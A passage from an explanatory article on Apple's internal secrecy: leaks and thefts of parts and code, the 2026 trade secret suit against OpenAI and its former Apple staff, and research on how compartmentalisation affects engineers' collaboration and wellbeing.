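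In these statements, "repository" refers to shared folders of documents and technical files, though programmers often use the word for a store of source code. The case was about hardware, and the five categories of trade secret that Apple listed cover hardware design, manufacturing, components, testing, and the supply chain, but not software source code. Apple may well apply similar limits to its code, and may even use Access Manager to do so, but its description of the file storage doesn't establish either.

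It also does not show that the limits always work. Apple says it cuts off employees' access to network storage when they leave, but it alleges that Chang Liu, one of the engineers it is suing, could still open the storage in February 2026, more than two weeks after his last day. Apple blames an authentication bug it had not known about.

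## Leaks and thefts despite the restrictions

Apple hides unfinished products mainly so that it can surprise people with the finished ones, an aim its security staff call "surprise and delight". Jenny Hubbert, who trained employees in confidentiality, used the phrase in a June 2017 briefing on leaks. The Outline obtained audio of the briefing and described it in *Leaked recording*. Apple used nearly the same words about its launches when it sued OpenAI in 2026.

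Lashinsky reported the commercial argument for secrecy in 2012. Secrecy brings free publicity at launch, while leaks lead customers to stop buying the current model and give rivals more time. In April 2018 Apple repeated the last two points in a memo to staff and added that a leaked product sells less when it comes out. Bloomberg's *Apple Warns Employees to Stop Leaking Information to Media* (2018) printed the memo, which gave no figures for these losses. In May 2017 Tim Cook had blamed weak iPhone sales on frequent reports about future models. The Outline's *Apple's needless cult of secrecy* found this odd, because a new iPhone had come out every autumn since 2011 and buyers knew another was coming. But buyers also learned from the 2017 leaks that the next phone would be a major redesign, which gave them a better reason to wait than the usual autumn release, though nobody outside Apple knows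 how many did.

Secrets of this kind lose most of their value on launch day. Apple also protects knowledge that stays useful for years, such as which manufacturing methods its engineers tried and rejected. Apple argued in the OpenAI complaint that a competitor with this knowledge could skip years of research.

Need-to-know rules prevent some losses of information better than others. An employee may tell a blogger about a new product, often out of excitement. One fact or photograph can spoil a launch, so limiting how many people know helps a good deal. An engineer may instead copy files for a new employer, who probably wants detailed knowledge of one subject. Compartments keep most other subjects from that engineer, but the competitor hired him for his own. Other people leave with old files still on their phones, without meaning to take anything. Compartments affect which files they had, but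 only careful exit procedures on their last day get the files back.

### Leaks to the press and the public

The best figures on Apple's leaks are for stolen device backs. David Rice, who ran the company's global security team, said at the 2017 briefing that thieves had valued the back of an iPhone or MacBook above any other part because its shape reveals the product's design. Black-market buyers advertised at bus stops and factory dormitories in China, and some paid a worker up to a year's wages for a stolen part. Workers hid parts between their toes, threw them over fences or flushed them down toilets to recover them from the sewer. In 2013 Apple repurchased about 30,000 stolen iPhone 5C backs, 19,000 of them before it announced the phone.

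Rice said thieves took 387 backs in 2014, 57 in 2015 and, in 2016, four of the 65 million that Apple's suppliers made. These are Apple's own counts, and Rice, a security chief, gave them to an audience he wanted to impress. At least one of his other numbers doesn't add up. He said 40 factories screened 2.7 million people a day and 221 million a year, but at that daily rate they would have reached the yearly total in 82 days. Still, thefts fell so much that some errors in the counts wouldn't change the overall trend.

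Need-to-know rules can't have done much to stop the thefts, because a worker who polishes the back of a phone has to see it. Apple stopped the thefts by searching people at the gate, which works for metal parts but doesn't prevent leaks through conversations or emailed files.

As factory security improved, Apple's own offices became the larger source of leaks. Rice said that 2016 was the first year in which the company's campuses leaked more than all its suppliers combined. Investigators caught two major leakers that year, one at the online store and one who had worked on iTunes for about six years. People outside the hardware teams can learn secrets because a store has to prepare to sell a product before it is made public. Lee Freedman, who led investigations, said that leakers looked just like the people in his audience. Some had been angry about a bad review, but often they loved the products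 and said too much. One investigation of a campus leaker took three years.

Three months after the briefing, an employee sent Apple blogs a link to the final version of iOS 11, four days before Apple planned to announce the iPhone X. The software contained details of the phone's hardware and a new Apple Watch. Apple had spent years giving each team access to only its part of the product, but the finished operating system had to combine all the parts, so one person with a link could reveal most of what the compartments had protected. Apple identified and fired him within days, according to the 2018 memo.

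The same memo described a leak from a meeting about Apple's software plans, where Craig Federighi, the head of software engineering, had said that some iPhone features would be late. Hundreds of engineers attended and thousands more received the details. They presumably needed them, because a delay to one feature changes other teams' schedules. Limiting access to people with a work reason therefore still left Apple with thousands of possible suspects. Apple caught the leaker anyway, and he told investigators he had done it because he thought nobody would find him.

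Apple said in the memo that it had caught 29 leakers in 2017 and that police had arrested 12 of them. The 29 included employees, contractors and people at suppliers. The number is hard to interpret without the total number of leaks. The memo also gave no figure for earlier years, and even a rise could mean either that more people were leaking or that Apple had become better at catching them. Employees then leaked the memo, as somebody had leaked the briefing.

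Source code has leaked too. In 2016 a junior employee copied the code for iBoot, a core part of the iPhone's startup software, and gave it to five friends in the jailbreaking community, people who remove Apple's restrictions from their own iPhones. MacRumors, drawing on an investigation by the news site Motherboard, reported that he wasn't unhappy at Apple and that his friends had encouraged him. They meant to keep the code to themselves, but copies spread in 2017, and in February 2018 somebody put it on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. Apple had it taken down, but by then many people had a copy.

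One of the friends said the employee had taken "everything, all sorts of Apple internal tools and whatnot". If that is accurate, a junior employee could access a lot of sensitive code in 2016. He may have needed some of it for his work, and the friend may have exaggerated, so the quote is weak evidence about how Apple divides its code. The damage was limited because, according to Apple, the code was three years old and its products' security didn't depend on keeping source code secret.

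Access can also pass from a cleared person to someone who was never cleared. In July 2025 Apple sued a technology analyst and a YouTuber over leaked details of the unreleased iOS 26. According to Law360's *Apple Inc. v. Ramacciotti et al* (2025), Apple alleged that the analyst had got into a development iPhone belonging to an employee who has since left the company. On that account, the employee had a proper reason to have the phone, and the leak happened because someone else used it.

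### Engineers who left with files

Xiaolang Zhang, the car engineer whose clearance the FBI described, returned from paternity leave in April 2018 and told his supervisor that he was resigning, planned to move to China and wanted to work for XMotors, a Chinese electric-car company. The supervisor found him evasive and called in Apple's product security team. Apple's records showed a surge in his searches and downloads from the project's databases in the days before he resigned. Cameras had filmed him entering the labs on a Saturday night and leaving with a large box. Zhang admitted taking circuit boards and a server, and copying files to his wife's laptop. FBI agents arrested him at San Jose airport in July 2018 before a flight to Beijing. He pleaded guilty in August 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison in February 2024.

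Jizhong Chen's alleged theft was discovered after a colleague saw him taking photographs inside the car project's building in January 2019. The FBI alleged that he had more than 2,000 project files on a personal drive and had applied for a job at a Chinese competitor. Agents arrested him shortly before he was due to fly to China. No conviction of Chen seems to have been widely reported, so these remain allegations. In 2023, prosecutors made similar claims against Weibao Wang, the software engineer on the same project, who had left for China in 2018.

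Zhang and Chen both had permission to be on the project, so Apple did not initially detect a problem from its access records, though investigators later used them to see what Zhang had opened. A supervisor noticed that Zhang was behaving oddly, and a colleague was uncomfortable about Chen's camera.

Apple has since relied more on civil suits. Apple's *Complaint* (2025) against Di Liu, a former Vision Pro engineer, makes a single claim, that he broke the Intellectual Property Agreement all employees sign. Apple accused him of moving thousands of documents to personal cloud storage shortly before he left for Snap. A contract claim is probably easier to win than a trade secret claim, because Apple doesn't have to prove that each document had value as a secret. The following month, Apple brought a trade secret claim against a former employee who had joined the Chinese phone maker Oppo. Oppo asked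 to be dismissed from the case, arguing that Apple had not alleged that Oppo received any trade secrets, according to Law360's *Apple Inc. v. Shi et al* (2025).

### What compartments change about a theft

Compartments ought to make any given project less likely to be stolen. In a hypothetical company with 2,000 engineers and ten projects, each engineer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing everything he can open. If everyone can open everything, the chance that somebody steals a given project is about 86 percent. If each project admits only its own 200 engineers, the chance falls to about 18 percent. The company should expect two thieves in either case, but with compartments each steals one project instead of ten. Compartments also leave investigators of a leak with 200 initial suspects instead of 2,000.

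Thieves aren't spread evenly, though. A car company that wants Apple's car designs will recruit from Apple's car team, where everyone worth recruiting already has access, so the 18 percent figure is too optimistic for a project that competitors want badly. Within the project, the rule offers no protection, since a cleared engineer can take whatever his work lets him read. To reduce such theft, Apple would have to divide the project again, as it did with its core employees, or watch for unusual downloads and act on them before the person's last day.

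The arithmetic also leaves out managers. A vice president who oversees ten teams may know as much as all of them together. Compartments make such a person a more valuable recruit, because nobody below them knows what all ten teams are doing.

### Apple's case against OpenAI

On 10 July 2026, in its largest dispute over secrets, Apple sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products, and two people who had left Apple to work there. Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Chang Liu, a different person from Di Liu, was an electrical engineer on the iPhone for eight years. Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI, which plans to sell its own devices.

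Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop when he left in January 2026. In February he found that he could still open Apple's network storage, through the authentication bug described earlier, and wrote to a colleague at Apple, "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny." Apple claims he downloaded dozens of files over several weeks while working on OpenAI's hardware. One presentation covered how Apple builds and tests its main circuit boards, including which machine can diagnose which fault. Apple says its logs show that the few other people affected by the bug took nothing.

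The colleague matters as much as the bug because she still had clearance after Apple ended Liu's. According to Apple, she kept him informed about current projects and vendor decisions for months, and he told her which folders to study before her own interview at OpenAI. Storage permissions can't stop someone who is still cleared for a project from telling a former colleague about it.

Apple's claims about Tan mostly concern job interviews. It alleges that he asked candidates about unannounced products by their internal code names and told them to bring "Actual parts" from their work for "show and tell". One candidate was surprised that people could take parts out of the office. A former executive still remembers code names, and a candidate who hears one may assume there is nothing left to hide. Apple also alleges that Tan's team gave new hires an internal guide marked "Need to Know" that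 described Apple's security checks for departing employees.

Apple also says in its complaint that OpenAI had one of Apple's suppliers apply a secret metal-finishing process to OpenAI's products, after letting the supplier believe that Apple had agreed.

OpenAI responded on 3 August in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), a public post that included copies of messages and emails. It denied having or wanting Apple's trade secrets and said that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. It blamed Apple for Liu's continued access, saying the company often fails to close people's accounts properly when they leave. It also pointed out that Apple employees had asked Liu for help.

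The published messages suggest that some Apple employees found it quicker to ask Liu, who was by then at a competitor, than to find the right colleague inside Apple. On 27 January, five days after Liu's last day, an Apple employee asked him to recall a shipping decision and told him, "you are the best. Even if you don't work here anymore". The same person used Liu's personal iCloud account, with his permission, to copy his old work files until the end of the month. In March another question led to a group chat, where one Apple employee called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to leave.

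But the messages don't explain the downloads. In them, Liu tells colleagues where to find files and whom to ask, and nobody asks him to fetch documents from Apple's storage or to keep copies. OpenAI also chose which messages to publish and redacted the technical parts. The messages make it harder to see Liu as someone who simply broke in, but they leave Apple's more serious claims about him unanswered.

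The two companies also disagree about whether Apple gave any warning. Apple said in July that it had written to OpenAI in February and that OpenAI never responded. OpenAI published emails in which Apple's outside lawyer thanked OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, for a phone call that Chang had never made. The lawyer had meant that email for one of the former employees, a Mr. Wang, and apologized the next day. OpenAI now says Apple told it the company was "resolving any issues", but in the lawyer's email those words describe Wang's offer to cooperate with Apple. Both sides appear to have muddled the exchange, and neither company's summary is quite fair.

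### Work files in personal accounts

OpenAI's complaint about leftover access gained some support later in August, when the technology news site The Information reported on Apple's use of iCloud, its online storage service. MacRumors' *Apple's iCloud File Sharing Left Ex-Employees With Access to Secret Documents* summarized the findings. Apple encourages new employees to use their personal Apple accounts for work storage. Most accept because an iPhone can have only one main account signed in at a time and they don't want to carry two phones.

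Since the late 2010s, Apple has had a managed work folder in iCloud, which it removes when an employee leaves. But colleagues share many documents directly, outside that folder, and these stay among the employee's own files. More than half a dozen former employees told The Information that they had unintentionally kept confidential documents this way, including plans for launch events. Some still received notices when a colleague updated a file. Several were afraid to delete anything in case it attracted Apple's attention.

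Apple can check for a business reason before it shares a document and record who received it, but its compartments are still weakened if a copy stays in an employee's personal account. Former employees also said Apple didn't search their personal devices thoroughly enough to remove such files.

Rivos, a chip company Apple sued, claimed that Apple deliberately lets employees leave with files so that it has grounds to sue them and their new employers. The companies have since settled. Gerard Williams, whom Apple sued after he left to found the chip company Nuvia, accused Apple of trying to frighten employees out of leaving. The court rejected his claim, and Apple dropped its case against him in 2023. Apple says it doesn't sue people who keep iCloud files by accident, and carelessness explains why employees leave with files at least as well as a deliberate plan does.

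9to5Mac's *Apple's secrecy efforts partly undermined by lax work iCloud policy* noted that the report might make it harder for Apple to prove in court that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. Apple replied that nothing in its OpenAI filing concerned documents in iCloud.

### From the October agreement to the 481 alleged secrets

In August, Apple accused at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information when they moved to OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. On 13 October, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to produce some documents on a faster schedule and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

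At a hearing the next day, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, and OpenAI volunteered an agreement instead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that OpenAI will not use the disputed information while the case continues and must make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. The judge can enforce both promises. He called Apple's request to inspect every device and file store that might hold its secrets a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer said it would settle for a small group, because OpenAI had "a few bad apples" and not 400. That is narrower than Apple's accusation in July of misconduct at every level of the company.

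OpenAI accused Apple of much the same thing that day. It said that an employee who had moved from Apple to OpenAI and back had sent himself over a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device, and had presented OpenAI's plans to Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence for this. On 27 November OpenAI countersued. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), the countersuit alleged that the presentation took place in July at Apple's request, that Apple had pressed shared suppliers to reveal their work for OpenAI, and that one supplier had moved that work to its night shift.

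On 30 November, Apple asked the court to let it replace its original complaint with a longer one. The new version alleges the theft of at least 481 secrets, up from 104 in August, and attributes most of the new detail to evidence OpenAI had to hand over. *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* (Mekelburg) reported the main new allegation, that Tan had transferred tens of thousands of confidential files and his whole work mailbox to a personal computer. *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104* (Faisal, 2026) added that he allegedly did this in late January 2024, less than two weeks before his last day, using Migration Assistant, Apple's standard tool for moving to a new Mac.

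The files allegedly covered future product designs, parts costs across several generations, pricing strategy, and employees' salaries and ratings. Few engineers at Apple could have assembled such a collection, but Tan's job gave him access across many of the compartments. If the allegation is true, he took far more than Liu did, and he didn't need a bug to do it.

IT之家's *苹果升级对 OpenAI 的诉讼，指控前高管唐坦离职前拷贝了数万份机密文件*, a report from a Chinese technology site, describes what Apple says happened next. Tan consulted the files for more than a year, searching with Apple's code names. He put Apple's manufacturing costs into presentations about his new employer's devices and tried to remove confidentiality markings. In May 2025 he moved some files to an external drive before deleting them from the laptop, and he acknowledged the drive only after Apple asked about it in the lawsuit. Tan swore in August 2026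 that he took "diligent steps" to clear Apple's information from his devices, a statement Apple calls plainly false.

The defendants say iCloud syncing copied the files accidentally and unavoidably. That is plausible for some files, given the reporting on personal accounts. Migration Assistant can also copy many files its user never thinks about, so a man who wanted his family photographs might have copied everything else too. Neither explanation would account for searches by code name or Apple's costs appearing in a rival's slides, if Apple can prove them.

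By 2 December the court hadn't ruled on the new complaint, and no judge had decided whether the 481 items qualify as trade secrets or whether OpenAI has them. The number of items could shrink a great deal before the trial, which the court has set for 19 July 2027, according to Faisal.

### The leaks that never happened

The cases in this section all came to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how often the restrictions worked. Nobody has published a count of the leaks that Apple's rules prevented, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one, because Apple has no record of the employees who would have told a blogger about a new product if they had known about it.

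In 2017, Rice cited as a success that John Gruber, a well-known Apple blogger, had mocked the reporter Mark Gurman for having no interesting details about the HomePod speaker before its launch. But fewer people probably handle a new speaker than an iPhone, and that same summer the press published many accurate reports about the iPhone X. The public also knew about Apple's car project by then, but its designs were still mostly secret, and the technical files were worth more than the knowledge that the project existed.

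Seth Weintraub, who publishes 9to5Mac, said in 2017 that he almost had to go back to the original iPhone to find an Apple launch that had really surprised him. But people send his site Apple's secrets, and most customers don't read Apple blogs. A launch can still be news to them even after a bad leak.

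## What secrecy does to engineers' work

Nobody has measured how much Apple's secrecy rules hinder its engineers or can count the leaks the rules have prevented. Apple publishes no figures on delays or duplicated work, and no outsider has compared two of its teams that differed only in how freely they could talk. The evidence consists of testimony, mostly from former employees, and research on other organizations. The testimony is mixed, and some engineers who worked under Apple's tightest secrecy remember it fondly.

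### Focus, politics and quiet cancellations

The usual defence of internal secrecy, as Lashinsky reported it in 2012, is that it leaves people more time for their own work and too little information for office politics. The claim about focus is plausible. Steve Doil, a former supply-chain executive, told Lashinsky that anyone "distracted even a little bit" slowed the team down. In an open company, many distractions are requests to comment on other people's projects, and an engineer on a secret project presumably gets fewer of them. But Lashinsky's informants also described colleagues who cared intensely about the products and dreaded being the weak link, and such people would probably have worked hard without the secrecy.

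The claim about politics is weaker. Lashinsky limited it to employees below a certain level, and an observer with access to Apple's upper ranks told him that fights there could get "personal and ugly". Need-to-know rules also create an opening for politics that an open company lacks, because a team that has fallen behind can hide this by citing confidentiality, and other teams can't tell whether the reason is genuine. Chris Deaver, who worked in Apple's human resources department from 2015 to 2019, often had to step into disputes between teams. In a passage reprinted in MacDailyNews' *How Apple learned how to share in order to create AirPods Pro* (2022), he wrote that they were usually about "that team not sharing".

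Secrecy also lets a company change its mind without embarrassment. David Black spent nearly 12 years at Apple under Steve Jobs, in technical consulting and later in education marketing in Beijing. About three years after he left, he described this benefit in a Business Insider interview, *Here's Why Secrecy Is So Important At Apple*. If Apple abandoned a project, he said, "No one's going to be crying about the thing that wasn't released."

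A former Apple engineer who signs himself Luca gave the same reason in The Silicon Valley Engineer's *My Apple Black Project*, an undated newsletter. He saw little point in telling people about a project that might never be released, and Apple did eventually cancel his. He called the project Whitebird, an invented name, and said only that it had to do with Siri, Apple's voice assistant. His six teammates knew that he was working on something secret but couldn't ask what it was.

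Neither man mentioned that a company may repeat its failures if it quietly cancels projects and hides them from its own staff. Apple says its records of rejected manufacturing methods could save a competitor years of research. Those records would also help an Apple team starting on a similar problem, if that team could see them. Whether Apple has repeated failures this way isn't publicly known.

Ken Kocienda, who wrote the first iPhone's keyboard software, defended another benefit of secrecy, which is small teams. When Chen asked him in a 2019 interview whether Apple's secrecy was a feature or a bug, he talked mainly about team size. He said a group of about 20 engineers never had to decide whom to invite to a meeting, because everybody came. He thought a group twice that size might have added some features, but perhaps not to the same standard. He also said that a small team may lack some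 of the talent it needs, and that a team that isn't very diverse may struggle to design a product for everybody.

These are mostly the effects of a small team, and an open company can have small teams too. Secrecy did help keep the iPhone group small, since for a time Jobs personally approved everyone who joined. It didn't keep the car project small, which had 5,000 disclosed employees. People on a project that size are still restricted in whom they can talk to, and they can't make up for it by calling everybody into the hallway.

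### Work done twice

Black described Apple's groups as "kind of competing to do the same thing". One group might look for a packaging designer without knowing that another group was hiring one. Apple dealt with this by sending such requests through a single group. An employee in Black's position couldn't just ask the marketing team for help, because the team's instructions might conflict with his plans in ways he wasn't allowed to know about. He relied on managers above him to see which projects were about to conflict.

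This shifts the burden to senior managers more than it removes it. In an open company, the two people looking for packaging designers might notice each other's plans and sort it out informally. At Apple, as Black described it, they needed a senior manager who understood both projects well enough to spot the overlap and had time to act. Black said that such leaders needed "incredible insight" into the organizations below them.

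Duplication can be useful. Apple developed two designs for the first iPhone in parallel, and the executives who chose between them could see both, so the finished phone drew on each. Two groups that repeat each other's work by accident don't get this benefit, because neither can compare results. Large companies with open codebases also duplicate work, since no engineer can read two billion lines of code. Black's example came from hiring, not engineering, and his interview is good evidence of how the duplication arises but not of how common it was.

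### AirPods Pro and Chris Deaver's account

The most detailed complaint about Apple's secrecy is that teams learn too late that their parts don't fit together. Suppose separate teams are designing the microphone and battery for a wireless earbud, and in March the microphone team finds that it needs two extra millimetres. If the battery team hears about it that week, it can change a drawing. If the teams first compare designs in September, the battery team may have already ordered its manufacturing tools, and the change can delay the project by a month.

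Deaver described this pattern in an article for the business magazine Fast Company in May 2022. He had joined Apple in 2015 as an HR business partner, who advises the managers of particular groups. He admired the engineers and understood why the company kept secrets. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple's secrecy created engineer burnout, led to a Different Together collaborative approach*, which quotes the article at length, one brilliant new employee after another asked him how to work under such rules. They could discuss their projects only with some colleagues, didn't know which ones or when, and were afraid of ending up "fired or in jail".

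Deaver wrote that teams worked separately for months and came together only shortly before a launch. By then they needed daily meetings of five or six hours to fix everything. People burned out, and some wanted to leave, or at least never to work with a particular colleague again. His example was the first AirPods, Apple's wireless earbuds. They sold in the millions and created a new category, and Deaver didn't claim that the product had suffered. He asked how working this way had affected the people who made it.

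MacRumors' *AirPods Pro Development Pushed Apple Toward Less Internal Secrecy and Greater Collaboration* reported that Deaver and a business friend, Ian Clawson, had the idea of a small group of HR specialists and partners to look for a more transparent way for teams to work. The group found that Apple's camera engineers already held a weekly cross-team meeting, known as the Camera Braintrust. Each team's leader described its progress, its problems and what it needed from the other teams. Deaver credited these meetings with speeding up the development of Apple's camera technology.

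Deaver and his colleagues then coached the leaders and engineers working on what became the AirPods Pro, released in 2019, and that team also began holding regular open sessions. In a passage quoted in iMore's *How AirPods Pro proved Apple could be secretive without destroying products*, Deaver credited the sharing with bringing the product to life and said, "Yes, sharing could be done in the context of secrecy." Apple later extended a somewhat more open approach to other product teams under the name Different Together.

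Deaver was in a good position to see the conflicts because angry teams brought them to his department. But he probably saw an unrepresentative sample of Apple's projects, since teams that got along had no reason to call HR. He also has a stake in the story, because he helped to lead the reform it describes and retold it as a chapter of the leadership book *Brave Together*, excerpted in O'Reilly's *Think Different to Different Together*.

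AppleInsider's *AirPods Pro came from once secretive Apple teams learning to share* relayed Deaver's view that Apple had developed the original AirPods and AirPods Pro in radically different ways, but secrecy was not the only difference. The AirPods Pro team could build on a product that already worked and sold well. It presumably included people who had argued through similar problems the first time, and its members knew that the company's leaders wanted a successor. Any of these could have shortened meetings. Deaver gave no figures for meeting hours, resignations or late design changes on either product, and a fair test would need several teams with the new method and several without.

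His account also doesn't make clear whether the teams persuaded Apple to disclose more people or people who were already disclosed began telling each other more. The second reading better fits his remark about sharing within secrecy. It also fits iPhone in Canada's *How AirPods Pro Were Created According to a Former Apple HR Exec* (2022), which described the aim as openness between teams working on the same product. If that reading is right, Apple's engineers had been more secretive than the rules required, since the camera teams had worked together, presumably under the same rules.

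### Why engineers say less than they may

Engineers have a good reason to stay silent when they are unsure of the rules. Suppose an engineer is 95 percent certain that a colleague is cleared to know about a project, and a short conversation would save that colleague two days of work. Apple might gladly accept a 5 percent chance that one more employee learns about the project in return for those two days. But if the engineer believes the warnings from his first day, he faces a 5 percent chance of a reprimand or worse, while only his colleague saves time. So he says nothing, and nobody traces the lost time to him.

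Apple tells job candidates that collaboration there means "passionate, collaborative debate", but people can't debate a problem if half of them aren't sure they may mention it. A quick way to check who is cleared to discuss a project would remove much of the doubt. A regular meeting whose members have all been cleared in advance would do the same, and the Camera Braintrust seems to have been roughly that.

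An engineer who has permission to speak may also be unable to explain enough. When Kocienda asked the Japanese-text engineers for help with his keyboard, there was no real process for letting them in on the project, so he and they couldn't work out together whether their problems were alike. The problems turned out to be different, so letting the engineers in might have saved him little more than the time it took to find that out.

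Luca's experience suggests another problem with secrecy. He thought the Whitebird team was making obviously wrong choices, but he couldn't convince the project leader. He went back to his old team after four months and left Apple two months later, partly for this reason. He blamed his own lack of persuasiveness, not secrecy, which he enjoyed. But an engineer on a small secret team who loses an argument with the project leader has few other experts to ask for a second opinion, unlike an engineer in an open company. The project's cancellation doesn't prove him right, since companies also cancel sound projects.

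### What other organizations report

Liebeskind (1997), in *Keeping Organizational Secrets*, sorted the ways a firm can protect its knowledge into rules, compensation schemes and structural isolation. Apple's ban on discussing a project with colleagues who aren't cleared to know about it is a rule, and its walls and separate badge areas are structural isolation. Compensation schemes reward people for staying, for example with shares they lose if they leave early. Unlike the other two methods, these schemes don't stop engineers from talking to colleagues. Liebeskind concluded that keeping secrets by these means is "both difficult and costly".

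*Knowledge protection in firms* (2018) looks more closely at the drawbacks of secrecy in a Hewlett-Packard research laboratory. The researchers interviewed five people at one site with more than 60 staff, from a research engineer up to the laboratory's director. The interviewees talked more about delay than about the worse decisions or reduced creativity the researchers had expected. On one software project, managers had put identifying tags in each copy of the source code so that they could trace a leaked copy to its recipient. The interviewees thought the method worked, but preparing the tagged copies delayed their distribution and made the project take longer.

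Delay matters because a company also protects its lead by reaching the market first. If secrecy slows the company down, it loses some of that lead in exchange for protection from imitators. The researchers admitted that five interviews at one site are a small basis for general claims. But the finding is what one would expect for the engineer with the crashing calendar, who will probably get the right answer from the other team but will have to wait for it.

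The Hewlett-Packard laboratory was more open than Apple. Its director said it had decided some years earlier to keep as much information as possible open to its own employees, because the exchange of ideas outweighed the risk. Staff guarded clients' information more closely than their own inventions, and the laboratory left many decisions about sharing to their judgement. One engineer said that if he saw the company about to make a bad mistake, he would prevent it by telling a colleague something he wasn't supposed to and asking him to keep it to himself. An Apple engineer who did the same could be fired. The laboratory could be this open partly because its research was often of little use to anyone without similar equipment, whereas any blogger can use a photograph of an unreleased iPhone.

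### Does separation make the work worse?

Slower work might still be better. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer tested a related idea in a 2018 paper, *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*. They gave groups of three the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Members of some groups always saw one another's latest routes, members of others never did, and the rest saw them only from time to time.

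Groups whose members always saw each other's routes did well on average but explored less, so they found the best possible route less often. Groups whose members worked entirely alone found it more often but did worse on average. Groups with occasional contact did about as well as the better of the other two on each measure. Their members learned from each other and still tried ideas of their own.

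This gives some support to Apple's separation of teams, and more to the weekly meeting. Teams that come together only just before a launch get months of independent thought but little chance to learn from each other's ideas. However, the participants in the experiment were all solving the same problem, like the teams behind Apple's two competing phone designs or the rival groups that Black described. A battery team and a microphone team are solving different problems, and their solutions have to fit inside one plastic shell. They gain little from not knowing about each other's work, so they probably need more contact than the experiment suggests.

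Nagappan, Murphy and Basili ran another test in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), using defect records from Windows Vista, Microsoft's 2007 operating system. For each of more than 3,000 program files, they calculated eight measures of the organization behind it, including how many engineers had worked on it, how many of them had since left, and how widely the work was spread across the company. They used these measures to predict which files would be prone to failures after release. About 86 percent of the files they flagged were failure-prone, and they caught about 84 percent of all the failure-prone files. Models based on the code itself, such as its complexity or how much of it had changed, did worse.

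The Microsoft study's result doesn't clearly count against Apple, though it is sometimes read as a warning about silos. The study linked failures to files that many scattered groups had changed, and a company that closes its code lets fewer people from other teams change it. Open companies can get much of that protection too, as Google did in 2015 by requiring an owner's approval for each change. The study also couldn't show that the organization caused the failures, since a difficult component may attract many engineers because it keeps breaking. Microsoft's engineers weren't working under Apple's disclosure rules, so the study can't show how secrecy affects defects.

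Gurman's sources blamed the unstable test versions of iOS 13 on the way teams added unfinished features, and nobody he quoted blamed secrecy. Staff at any company with thousands of engineers and a fixed autumn release would recognize that problem, and some would also have sat through six-hour meetings like Deaver's.

### Calls, corridors and the return to the office

After the pandemic, Apple required many staff to return to its offices. *Apple cracking down to enforce its RTO policy*, a newsletter article for software engineers by Gergely Orosz (2023), describes a British engineer whose team was spread over several places. Apple's secrecy rules barred the engineer from taking calls in a shared workspace, where colleagues not cleared to know about the project might overhear, and the office had too few private rooms. The engineer therefore found it harder to stay in touch with the team at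 the office than at home.

Apple's attendance rule and its shortage of rooms were to blame as well as secrecy. The company had hired heavily in London during the lockdowns and ran short of space when people returned, so it rented three more floors. A company without Apple's rules would have had the same shortage, but its engineers could have taken the call at their desks, though they might have annoyed their neighbours. Another London engineer told Orosz that the office was often almost empty. If the two worked in the same building, there may have been nobody to overhear a call at a desk, which Apple's rules still prohibited.

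In 2022, Apple wanted staff in the office three days a week from 23 May, partly for the "serendipity" of bumping into colleagues. A group of employees calling itself Apple Together objected in an open letter to the company's executives. According to MacRumors' *Apple Employees Protest Hybrid In-Person Work Plan* (2022), the group replied that Apple had itself hampered communication and strengthened its silos. Its groups often had their own buildings, where people from other groups couldn't work, which limited chance meetings between them.

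The point is fair, but the employees who made it were campaigning for remote work and had reason to play down the value of the office. TechRadar's *Apple employees rise up against return to office orders* put the group at 250 of about 165,000 employees, and a few thousand more had joined an internal chat channel about remote work. Secrecy isn't the only reason for separate buildings, since a company organized by expertise tends to seat its experts together. People who share a project can have useful chance meetings even in a locked building, as they did in Kocienda's hallway.

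Some secrecy rules conflict with engineers' work. *Listen Do You Want to Know a Secret*, in strategy+business, noted that Apple's staff couldn't take prototypes off campus but had to test future products in real-world settings. A phone that works well in Cupertino may drop calls on a train. Apple must have made exceptions, since engineers have lost prototypes in public places, and each exception brings back some of the risk of leaks.

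### Strain and status

Keeping a secret for years is a burden on engineers that project schedules don't show. Lashinsky reported in 2012 that Jobs's threats of prosecution gave one employee nightmares. A former engineer told him that friends had been reprimanded for talking too much and that it was best not to discuss work at all. Luca, by contrast, called it "just cool" that his teammates knew he had a secret and couldn't ask about it.

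*Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024) reports a series of studies with more than 12,000 participants in Britain and the United States, though not specifically Apple's staff. In these studies, keeping an employer's secret made people feel more isolated, which goes with stress, and also more important, which goes with finding the job meaningful. The research suggests that both reactions are common and that one person can have both.

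One of the studies asked 460 full-time employees to recall a secret and rate how it made them feel. Some recalled an employer's secret that they kept only from outsiders, others recalled one that they also kept from some colleagues, and a comparison group recalled a coworker's personal secret. Average isolation was 1.96 for the coworker's secret, 2.34 for the employer's secret kept only from outsiders, and 2.78 for the one also kept from colleagues. Hiding a secret from colleagues brought no significant gain in status or meaning. The researchers treated this comparison as exploratory and hadn't predicted its result, but it suggests that internal secrecy makes the person keeping the secret feel more isolated, with little benefit in return.

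The effects look small in everyday working life. Slepian and colleagues also analysed a 2016 government survey of about 8,400 US federal employees. About a third had access to national security secrets or had recently signed a nondisclosure agreement. On a five-point scale, they reported slightly more stress than the rest, by 0.06 points, and slightly more meaning, by 0.13 points, with no consistent difference in overall job satisfaction. People who hate secrecy may avoid such jobs or leave them early, so the survey could miss those whom it hurts most. Press accounts of Apple have the opposite bias, because the people who speak to journalists have usually left.

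### Hiring for a job that can't be described

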